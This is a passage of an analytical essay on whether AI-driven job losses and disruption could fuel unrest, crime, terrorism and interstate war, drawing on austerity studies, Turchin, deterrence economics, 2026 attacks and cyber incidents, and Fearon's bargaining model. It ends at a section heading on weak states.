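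Spending cuts appear to matter more than the slump. In the model, when the economy is shrinking by 2 percent, raising the cut from 1 to 10 percent of GDP increases the predicted number of incidents per 10 million people from 0.1 to 0.7. Keeping the cut at 1 percent but deepening the slump from 2 to 10 percent increases it only to 0.27. Part of the reason may be that people can more easily blame the government for a budget cut, which a minister has to announce, than for a recession. Tax rises had no clear effect.

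The study defines unrest broadly, so a peaceful demonstration of 100 people counts as one incident. Strikes, demonstrations and riots account for most of the effect, and assassinations and coups for little of it. The link also appears only in democracies. Much of what the study measures is therefore people exercising their right to protest, which is far less serious than a state losing control.

### Turchin and the rival elites

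Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, focuses more on people near the top of society. In *Ages of Discord* (2016) and *End Times* (2023), he argues that when wages stagnate for decades, the gains from economic growth go to owners and employers. More people become rich, and many others seek the degrees that lead to wealth and influence. The number of powerful positions barely grows, so more of the people who want one miss out. Turchin calls this surplus of candidates elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out turn against the establishment and find followers among the people whose wages stagnated.

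Turchin combines these pressures in a political stress index:

Ψ = M × E × F.

M is the potential for mass mobilisation, which rises when wages fall behind the growth of the economy and when more people are young and live in cities. E measures competition within the elite, and F rises with public debt and distrust of the government. Because the index multiplies the three, a 50 percent rise in each more than triples the total. Widespread poverty produces little stress in this model if the elite is small and united, which fits the idea that angry people also need organisers. AI could raise all three at once by lowering wages, replacing junior lawyers and analysts, and reducing tax revenue.

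In 2010, Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that instability in the United States and western Europe would grow over the following decade. Ten years later, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reported that demonstrations and riots had increased. The prediction impressed many people after the American protests of 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

The main criticism is that one successful forecast is very little evidence. Turchin did not specify how little unrest would have proved the forecast wrong, and it covered only one decade in a group of countries that influence one another. The unrest of 2020 also had immediate causes that are not in the index, such as the pandemic and the police killing of George Floyd. Many historians add that a modeller who already knows when past crises happened can choose indicators that fit them. Turchin replies that the theory predicts pressure,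 not the event that sets off the unrest. This reply is reasonable, as Granovetter's crowd shows, but it makes the theory harder to prove wrong. The theory is more useful for identifying pressures than for predicting when a crisis will happen.

### How many jobs AI has taken

All of this depends on AI displacing workers on a large scale, which it had not clearly done by October 2026. That month, the head of the IMF saw no apparent impact on the job market. AI may already have reduced employment for some groups, though. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no similar fall.

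Other research from 2025 found little change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than during earlier technological shifts. These findings are compatible with the payroll study, because young people in highly exposed jobs are such a small part of the workforce that even a steep fall in their employment would barely show in national figures. The effects of AI are also hard to separate from those of higher interest rates or a hiring slump in the technology industry. All three studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks, so they are weak evidence about the next few years.

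Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate about half of junior office jobs in fields such as law and finance within one to five years. The World Economic Forum projects that AI and several other economic trends will eliminate 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and create 170 million new ones.

If the job losses come, they may hit graduates in large cities, who have more alternatives than the farm labourers of 1830 had, unless AI eliminates those too. These graduates also have more practice at organising and more status to lose. Young people already tend to dislike AI. In a March 2026 NBC poll, unfavourable views outnumbered favourable ones by 44 percentage points among people aged 18 to 34, while men over 50 were slightly favourable overall.

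### Protest and violence in 2026

Most opposition to AI in 2026 was peaceful, and much of it concerned data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI systems. Residents objected to the amount of water and electricity these centres need. On 6 and 7 November, a coalition planned protests at 85 places across Europe to demand a moratorium on large data centres. About a hundred people entered a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam, according to Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026). Occupying a site may be illegal, but it is not violence against people. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the American movement remarkably nonviolent and struggled to find examples of arson or vandalism at data centres.

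There were exceptions. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes arrests of residents at public meetings and threats to local officials. In September, protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

The two most serious attacks came in April. On 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported. Police had made no arrest by late October.

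Four days after the shooting, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set the gate on fire. Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. They allege that he travelled to California to kill Altman and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026)). He also faces state charges, including two of attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. At a hearing in July, new details emerged about his mental health, and the judge set a date for a preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

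The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, concluded that both attacks met its definition of terrorism. But Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reports that nobody died and that the think tank found no link between the attackers and no sign of a coordinated campaign. AI-critical organisations distanced themselves from the attack on Altman's home, according to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group.

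Neither attack is good evidence that job loss leads to violence. The note in Indianapolis was about data centres, and investigators found writings in which Moreno-Gama warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) covers both cases with a broader theory that AI can create the conditions for political violence, even if violent people never use it, by threatening livelihoods, trust in government, and people's identity and relationships.

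Veilleux-Lepage gives most weight to an "accountability gap". When an algorithm refuses someone's benefits, the people who designed it may have made the relevant choices months earlier, without knowing about the claimant. If no individual clearly made the decision, anger may shift to whoever is visible, such as a chief executive, a councillor or the owner of a building. Rapid change makes this worse because new laws, retraining and court cases take years, and people who see no lawful remedy are more likely to consider breaking the law.

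Hundreds of millions of people share these grievances, but fewer than a handful have allegedly acted on them violently. Veilleux-Lepage accepts this and claims only that the grievances are necessary for such violence. Personal circumstances and radicalisation would still have to explain why one person in many millions attacks. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges relying on historical analogies and early cases without testing the claims on a representative dataset. The accountability gap may also be less distinctive than it sounds, since people refused a loan or a benefit by a large bureaucracy have long struggled to find out who decided.

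### Poverty and terrorism

Even if AI made many people poor, it would not necessarily produce many terrorists. Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková (2003) compared 129 members of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group, who had died in action with Lebanese people of similar age. About 28 percent of the fighters came from poor families, compared with 33 percent of the general population, and 47 percent had attended secondary school, compared with 38 percent. Studies of other groups have often found the same pattern. Unlike a riot, a terrorist attack may need only one or two people, so the motives of a tiny minority matter more than average incomes.

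However, such a sample includes only the fighters an organisation accepted, not everyone who wanted to join. If armed groups prefer capable recruits, poor volunteers may be common and still rarely appear among the dead. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor (2012) found evidence for this in Palestinian suicide attacks. When unemployment was high, organisations sent better educated and more experienced attackers and could assign them to more important targets. Job losses could therefore make terrorism more effective without making poor people more likely to choose it. This is a particular concern if AI displaces engineers and programmers. However, the evidence comes from established organisations in a long conflict, and no comparable organisation opposes AI.

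### Propaganda and recruitment

Extremists of several kinds already use AI to produce images, translate speeches and alter material to evade moderators. Veilleux-Lepage cites researchers who found about 8,000 AI-generated images in far-right channels on the messaging service Telegram. This doesn't show that anyone joined a movement because of the images.

Experiments on persuasion come closer to measuring an effect. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) showed more than 8,000 Americans either real foreign propaganda or articles on the same subjects by GPT-3, an early language model. About 24 percent of people who had read nothing agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original articles and 44 percent of those who read the machine-written ones. When people edited the model's instructions or selected its best articles, the output was at least as persuasive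 as the original. A small group could therefore produce competent propaganda at very low cost, and newer models are much better writers. But the experiment measured agreement just after reading, and agreeing with an article is very different from joining a violent group.

Models can also talk people out of false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue with about 2,000 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. It is unknown which effect is larger outside the laboratory, partly because people looking for extremist material are unlikely to seek out a chatbot that disagrees with them.

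People have also used AI to help plan several attacks, including a school stabbing in Finland and the bombing of a fertility clinic in California, both in May 2025. Veilleux-Lepage notes that it is unclear whether AI gave the attackers anything they could not have found elsewhere. In such cases, AI may have amplified the threat or been only incidental.

### When security agencies treat dissent as extremism

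American security agencies have begun to treat opposition to technology as a category of extremism. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* (2026) describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, which share intelligence between federal and local police. In one report, a New York police intelligence bureau predicted that AI's effects over the next five years "may fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest". The bureau also warned of "anti-tech violent extremist activity", a label that WIRED could not find in the public guides to domestic extremism. Its forecast is similar to the argument that job losses will lead to unrest, but is not evidence that unrest is coming.

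A bulletin from a fusion centre in Philadelphia is more troubling. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that the centre searched social media for hostile posts about data centres. The centre listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning disruptive speech and protest that the US constitution protects, as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. Its examples included a Facebook meme and references to the science fiction novel *Dune*. The centre admitted it had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area.

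The shots at Gibson's home show that the police face a real threat, but hostile opinions are almost useless for finding the next attacker. Suppose 50 million Americans strongly dislike AI and five of them are prepared to attack someone. A screening method that identified all five and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would still put half a million innocent people under suspicion. Specific threats, weapons purchases and visits to a target's home are much better leads.

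Broad suspicion could also make violence more likely. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, and Veilleux-Lepage both warn against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security threat, and Veilleux-Lepage argues that this would convince more people that lawful protest is useless. *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, goes further and describes the extremism label as a way to silence critics and free technology companies from democratic limits. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that AI industry groups spent months lobbying to let AI companies and federal law enforcement share more information about US citizens with each other.

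Nobody has measured whether this surveillance has pushed any opponent of AI towards violence. For now, opponents can also stop projects by voting, which gives them much less reason to attack the councillors who approve them. Data centres were a major issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, and voters strongly opposed them.

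## Crime when attacks are cheap and policing is overstretched

Most thieves and fraudsters want money, unlike rioters and people who attack politicians, who usually act out of anger or conviction. AI could increase crime for profit by making it easier to commit. It could also leave police with more cases than they can investigate, so offenders would be less likely to be punished.

### How deterrence can fail

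In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that offenders weigh the benefits of a crime against its risks, much as people do with other decisions. In the simplest version of this theory, a crime pays if

G > p × F.

Here G is the gain, p is the chance of punishment and F is the penalty in dollars. Suppose a fraud brings in $500 and the penalty is as bad as losing $10,000. If police and courts punish 6 percent of frauds, the expected penalty is $600, and someone who thinks only about money stays honest. If the number of frauds doubles but police and courts can handle only as many cases as before, the chance of punishment falls to 3 percent. The expected penalty falls to $300, which is less than the $500 gain, so fraud becomes profitable on average.

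This process can reinforce itself. If the authorities can punish 60 frauds a year, 1,000 frauds give each offender a 6 percent chance of punishment. If fraud is profitable only when that chance is below 5 percent, it becomes profitable once there are more than 1,200 frauds a year. More people then commit fraud, which lowers the chance of punishment further. This is also hard to reverse. With 2,000 frauds a year, the authorities would have to punish more than 100 to make fraud unprofitable again, although 60 used to be enough. A temporary surge could therefore leave crime permanently higher.

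Real people differ in how much they could gain from crime and how much they fear prison, and many wouldn't steal even if they were sure of getting away with it. Crime therefore responds to policing more gradually than in the example. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, cites studies in Buenos Aires and London which both imply that 10 percent more policing reduces crime by about 3.5 percent. If offenders respond as strongly to the chance of punishment, an initial doubling of offences would attract more offenders until the number of offences levelled off at just under three times the original. Offences would keep growing only if halving the chance of punishment at least doubled them. This calculation is rough because the studies measured the effect of police guards rather than convictions.

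### When police stop work

A police strike is an extreme test of deterrence because everyone learns at once that the risk of arrest has fallen. On 7 October 1969, Montreal's police walked out over pay, and the city's firefighters joined them. According to Time's *Canada City Without Cops*, the first bank was robbed by 11:20 that morning, and shops began to close by noon. A newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past gives totals of at least 19 hold-ups and 10 bank robberies within a few hours. A taxi drivers' protest that evening turned into a riot. One police officer died, about 30 people were injured, and damage reached about $2 million before the army restored order, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)*. Montreal already had a problem with bank robberies and terrorist bombings, so the strike may not explain all of that day's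 crime.

The strike in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo in February 2017 was much deadlier. The Military Police, who patrol the streets, refused to work and demanded higher pay. Reuters' *Some Brazil police break strike following wave of homicides* (2017) describes looting, closed schools and hospitals, and a six-fold increase in murders within about a week. Police counted 143 killings in ten days, according to World Politics Review's *Brazil’s Police Strike Crisis Highlights Security Reform Failures* (2017). Dolzan (2017), a reporter for O Estado de S. Paulo, cites a police union's finding that more than half of the dead came from the poor outskirts of the state capital. The violence receded after more than 3,100 soldiers and federal police arrived and some of the strikers returned to work. The disruption was severe but temporary, and the state needed outside help to end it. The army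 could not have given that help to every state at once.

Violence that rises during a single police strike might have been rising anyway. *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) therefore compared daily homicides in Brazilian states with and without strikes, using 29 Military Police strikes between 2000 and 2019. Homicides were 45 percent above average during the strikes, with a 65 percent increase on the second and third days. Homicides were not trending upward just before the strikes, and deaths from car accidents did not increase, so the missing patrols are the most likely cause.

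Much of the killing was between gangs. Mancha examined a 2020 police strike in Fortaleza and found that suspected gang members accounted for about 70 percent of the extra homicides in districts that rival gangs were fighting over. Without police to intervene, each gang had more to gain from attacking and more reason to fear that the other would attack first. In a place without armed groups, a police strike might still increase theft but cause far fewer deaths.

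Brazil's Civil Police, who investigate crimes, also held 194 strikes in Mancha's data. These often lasted longer, but the average number of homicides during them was no different from usual. This suggests that patrols do more than investigations to prevent killings day to day. AI-assisted fraud would mostly take up detectives' time, so it might leave many crimes unsolved without making the streets much more dangerous. But the comparison is crude, and unsolved murders could encourage more violence over several years.

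A city that loses tax revenue is more likely to cut its police force than to lose the whole force at once. Mancha cites Eric Piza and Vijay Chillar's study of Newark, New Jersey, which laid off 13 percent of its police officers in November 2010. Crime then increased compared with neighbouring Jersey City, which had no police layoffs.

### Extra police in Buenos Aires

The effect of police on crime is usually hard to measure because governments often send more officers where crime is rising. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) avoided this problem in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* by studying Buenos Aires after a terrorist attack. In July 1994, terrorists bombed the city's main Jewish centre and killed 85 people. A week later, the government put 24-hour police guards on Jewish and Muslim institutions, whose locations were unrelated to local crime rates.

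Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied car thefts on 876 blocks, 37 of which contained a building under police guard. Thefts on the guarded blocks fell by 75 percent relative to blocks more than two blocks from any guard. Thefts one or two blocks from the guards did not clearly change. Arrests could not easily explain this pattern, because taking thieves off the streets would have reduced theft across the neighbourhood. Di Tella and Schargrodsky concluded that the sight of police deterred thieves.

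Donohue, Ho and Leahy, in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, suspected that the thieves had moved to nearby streets. The guards also coincided with a parking ban near the protected buildings, and some of the officers came from local stations, which may have left other streets with fewer patrols. They compared protected blocks with similar blocks at different distances. Relative to protected blocks, thefts rose on those within three blocks of a guard, but there was no clear difference between protected blocks and those further away. They thought the data were too limited for a firm conclusion, so the fall of 75 percent is weak evidence that the guards reduced car theft overall.

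Donohue and colleagues also mention that street crime in London peaked in the month after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when police moved to guard possible terrorist targets. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that responding to one threat can weaken protection against another.

### Job losses and crime

Unemployment can make crime more attractive even if policing stays the same, because people without a job have less income to lose if they go to prison. The best evidence comes from Brazil, which cut its import tariffs in the 1990s and exposed some regions to much more foreign competition than others. *Economic Shocks and Crime* (Dix-Carneiro, Soares and Ulyssea, 2018) found that crime rose temporarily in the regions with the largest tariff cuts. The study measured crime mainly by homicides, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

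The tariff cuts also affected public services and inequality, which could have increased crime. These followed a different timeline from jobs and wages, so Dix-Carneiro and colleagues could estimate their effects separately. They attributed 75 to 93 percent of the increase in crime to the labour market. Because the study compares regions, it cannot show how much the tariff cuts changed crime in Brazil as a whole.

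Recessions in richer countries have often not brought more crime. American unemployment doubled from 5 percent at the end of 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009, but police recorded fewer violent and property crimes in both 2008 and 2009. Unemployment benefits may have helped, and people who are at home all day can deter burglars. Crime had also been falling since the early 1990s, so the recession may have slowed the decline without reversing it. In an earlier version of the Brazilian study, *Local Labor Market Conditions and Crime*, Dix-Carneiro and colleagues contrasted their strong results with research on low-crime developed countries. Job losses from AI would probably lead to more violence in countries that already have high murder rates and little support for the unemployed.

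### What AI changes for offenders

AI can make crime profitable even if the chance of punishment stays the same, because it reduces the work involved. Most attempts at fraud fail, so a fraudster has to consider the cost of each attempt, c, and the chance that it succeeds, s. An attempt pays if

s × G > c + p × F.

Suppose one scam message in 10,000 brings in $500, so the average message earns 5 cents. If the fraudster lives abroad and has almost no chance of being punished, the main expense is writing the messages. A message that takes 20 cents' worth of someone's time loses money, but one that a language model writes for a cent makes a profit. The fraudster can then send millions of messages that would not have been worth writing before.

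The losses that victims link to AI are still fairly small. *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report* lists 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. Those losses are about 4 percent of the record $21 billion reported in Deltaplex News' *FBI Reports Record $21 Billion Lost to Cybercrime in 2025*. The Dallas Morning News (2026) describes the AI-related share as small but the numbers as rising. The true figure could be higher, because victims may not realise that a voice or letter was synthetic, but fraudsters would have carried out some of these scams without AI.

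AI can also do much of the work of breaking into computers. When a software maker publishes a security update, criminals can study it to find the flaws it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. This used to take skilled people. In November 2026, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* described criminals who run the whole process with language models and no human involvement. Google's researchers had found such a system on a server that its operator left unsecured, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. They also found that these systems are easy to notice and sometimes act on invented information. Google sells defences against such attacks, so it benefits from alarm about them. The server is good evidence that criminals have automated the work, but it does not show how much damage they have done.

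The FBI issued a similar warning on 13 November. Criminals had adapted an open-source AI program built to test network defences. In some cases they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, according to The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). The program also lets less skilled people attack several organisations at once. In one campaign, criminals stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that the FBI did not name any hospital or government department that criminals had breached with the program. A widely repeated figure of 2,250 affected organisations refers to attempted sign-ins.

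Police cannot respond to most of these attacks within three hours, so victims often rely on private firms to remove the intruders and restore their systems. The Legal 500 warns that these firms may not have enough staff during a surge. This shortage would resemble the one in the deterrence example, but slower responses would also increase the damage from each attack.

Hackers also target the police. In early December, the FBI warned that AI-assisted hackers had been attacking law enforcement bodies since October, according to Report's *FBI warns hackers increasingly use AI to target governments and companies* (2026). Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* describes a suspected breach of the FBI's national crime database, which officers use to check for wanted people and stolen cars. US officials suspect hackers linked to China, which denies involvement, and investigators have not established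 whether the hackers obtained sensitive information. Spying of this kind does little to help ordinary thieves, but if hackers shut such a database down, offenders with no connection to them would be harder to catch.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) found no evidence that AI had played a part. But Binance said in a preliminary report on 3 November that the thieves had used a fake job interview to get into an employee's computer, then misused one of the company's own AI tools to take control of two engineers' devices, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

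According to Binance, the route the thieves took included an internal AI tool. Nobody has shown that the theft would have failed without that tool, or that the thieves used AI to plan it. Some also suspected AI because the thieves moved the money so quickly, but Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that the analysis firm Elliptic found patterns typical of conventional automated programs and no sign of an AI agent making decisions. The theft is therefore poor evidence that AI has made large robberies possible.

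The theft did not cause a wider financial crisis either. Binance said it had replaced 98 percent of the affected assets and had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies responsibility. If the FBI is right, the threat of prison would have done little to deter the thieves, because their government would protect them. Security against such offenders depends almost entirely on making attacks fail.

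### Attackers and defenders

Researchers disagree about whether AI will make attacks more or less likely to succeed. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up* that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers. He says much software is insecure because companies earn more from new features than from fixing flaws, and hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff. AI could make fixes cheap and give even a small charity a virtual security team that works around the clock. In the longer run, it could help programmers prove mathematically that important software does what its designers intended.

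Barak also argues that defenders can stay ahead if law-abiding organisations control most of the world's computing power and use it well. This argument is more convincing when the attackers are criminal gangs than when they are governments, which can afford a lot of computing power. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt new tools sooner and so have an advantage in the short run.

Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at the cybersecurity firm Immunefi, is more worried about this period. He told The National that AI has made it cheap to find weaknesses, while people still fix them at human speed. If criminals need 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack, a hospital that takes ten days to install fixes is safe from those attacks. If AI lets criminals do it in one day, the same hospital is vulnerable for nine days each time. If AI also lets the hospital install fixes within hours, the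 danger largely disappears. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly ordinary organisations will change their habits. In August 2026, attackers who probably used AI hit hundreds of organisations through flaws in print-server software, four days after the flaws became public.

Installing every fix immediately is also risky. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that officials warned rushed fixes could cause outages. Optus cut off emergency calls in Australia in 2025 during a firewall upgrade, with no attacker involved. An operator of essential services may have good reason to test a fix for several days, but it remains open to attack during that time.

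Police can also become more productive. The FBI plans to use AI to sort evidence, analyse malicious software and decide which victims to notify first, according to CyberScoop. A single investigation can also stop a very large number of offences. Mondaq reports that the FBI and its partners shut down a service that used AI to help criminals impersonate well-known brands, and that investigators blame the service for an estimated $1.9 billion in losses. The deterrence example omits this effect because it assumes police deal with one fraud at a time.

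Better defences could still shift attacks onto weaker targets, as guards may have shifted car theft in Buenos Aires. The FBI found attackers entering large companies through less protected suppliers. Hospitals and small water companies may be slow to install fixes and have little money for security. An attack on one could interrupt treatment or the water supply. Barak therefore recommends helping smaller organisations install updates and monitor their networks, and thinks getting AI to defenders matters at least as much as keeping it from attackers.

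## How disruption could lead to war

Some of the hackers who attack companies and police forces appear to work for governments. If such an attack shut down a country's hospitals or power grid, that country might respond with military force. Disruption could also lead to civil war if a state became too weak to stop armed groups from forming. But war harms both sides, so even bitter rivals have good reason to settle. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why they sometimes fight instead.

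### Why rivals fail to settle

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each 10. War would leave each with 40 on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each between 40 and 60. If one state instead has an 80 percent chance of winning, war is worth 70 to it and 10 to its rival, and any split that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both than fighting. A state's military strength therefore explains why it gets a good deal, but not why it goes to war.

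One reason for war is private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. If two states dispute something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, then each expects to gain 60 from war. No split of the 100 gives both that much. They could try to correct each other's estimates, but a weak state has a motive to bluff, and a strong one may lose its advantage by proving its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia underestimated Japan's army. Russia would not have believed Japanese boasts, and Japan would have helped Russia prepare if it had explained how it planned to win.

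AI may make this problem worse. A state can use satellites to count a rival's tanks, but not to measure how good its hacking software is. A state that demonstrates such software also shows its rival which flaws to fix.

States may also fight even when they agree about each other's strength, because no court or police force can make them keep their promises. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. He also considers disputes over things that states can't divide, but finds this explanation for war less convincing because states can usually offer something else in exchange.

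Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while other people suffer the harm. Unrest at home may give leaders this kind of motive for war. Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, three days after a large protest against the government, although it had started planning the invasion months earlier.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

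The commitment problem is most serious when power is shifting. A simplified version of Fearon's model has two periods, today and tomorrow, and a prize worth 1 in each. A declining state would win a war with probability p₁ today and p₂ tomorrow, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. War lowers the declining state's payoff by c.

If the declining state attacks today, it can expect 2p₁ − c. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could expect from fighting then, which is p₂ − c. The best peace is therefore worth 1 + p₂ − c. The cost of war appears in both totals and cancels out, so war today is better if

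2p₁ − p₂ > 1.

With p₁ = 0.8, the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 0.6. The table shows two cases in which war costs 0.2.

| Value to the declining state | Chance falls to 0.3 | Chance falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Best offer today | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Offer tomorrow | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Best peace in total | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Result | War | Peace |

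Both states lose from the war in the middle column. If the rising state also loses 0.2 by fighting, it can expect only 0.2 from the war. A deal that gave the declining state three-quarters of the prize in both periods would be worth 1.5 to the declining state and 0.5 to the rising one. The rising state would promise this today, but tomorrow it would have no reason to hand over more than 0.1. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it does not fear a future attack.

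The formula assumes that war costs the same whenever the states fight it, that tomorrow matters as much as today, that the rising state makes the offers, and that war would still be worth fighting tomorrow, so c is less than p₂. Changing these assumptions can change the result. For example, if the declining state made tomorrow's offer, it could demand 0.5, because the rising state would also give up something to avoid a war. Peace would then be worth 1.5, and the fall to 0.3 would not cause a war.

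In Fearon's own version, which has no last period and gives less weight to later ones, a fast shift in power is much more dangerous than a slow one. If each period counts 90 percent as much as the one before, and the losses from war equal five periods of the prize, even a sudden fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7 leads to war, because one period of generous concessions can't make up for a long future on worse terms. If the same fall happens in ten equal steps, the rising state can compensate its rival at each step and avoid war.

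In 1914, Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk a war, though Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war. A country in disarray can also tempt a rival to attack if the rival expects it to recover. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, after a revolution and purges had weakened Iran's army, and Iraq's advantage would probably have shrunk if it had waited. A long blackout or a paralysed government could create a similar opportunity.

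The model is better at explaining why war is possible than at predicting it. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that the model implies rising states should keep the peace while they grow stronger, but Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads. Even if AI clearly made these conditions more common, nobody could predict which crisis would end in war.

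### Fear of a decisive AI lead

AI could shift power unusually fast if it led to superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that developed it first might be able to disable its rival's weapons or produce far better ones. That prospect could make the future seem all or nothing, which Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists as one of three ways AI could bring about a catastrophic war, along with new weapons and automated military command. Martin considers war the biggest threat in the overview, but its scores for likelihood and severity are based on intuition.

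Suppose, in Fearon's longer model, that two states are evenly matched, but one expects to lose everything from the next period on. If the prize is worth 1 per period and each period counts 90 percent as much as the one before, the prize is worth 10 in total. For the state that expects to lose, an immediate war is worth 5 minus the damage from fighting, while peace is worth at most 1. It attacks if the damage would be less than 4, or 40 percent of the prize's total value. Because it acts on what it expects, it could start a war over an AI lead that its rival would never have gained.

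*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this fear to keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, and could go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but under MAIM states act before a rival succeeds instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack. In the terms of the model, sabotage prevents the shift in power and does much less damage than a full war.

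Rivals planning to sabotage each other's AI projects would have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can track chips and data centres more easily than better algorithms. Governments could therefore miss a rival's progress. The model that China's DeepSeek released in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Governments could also mistake a harmless project for a threat. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might take this for a push towards superintelligence and sabotage the project. A very fast breakthrough would leave little time to check, and each side might strike early because it expected the other to do so.

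Sabotage might also fail. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress, and argues that nobody can monitor the proposed limits on AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

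In reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that building superintelligence gives states a reason for conflict whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, and Fearon's model supports it. But it doesn't show that MAIM would make war less likely. MAIM's effect on the risk of war depends on whether governments could recognise a dangerous project in time and stop it without bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measures to help with this, including ways to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest using AI in inspections, but the tools for this don't exist yet.

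### Weak states and civil war

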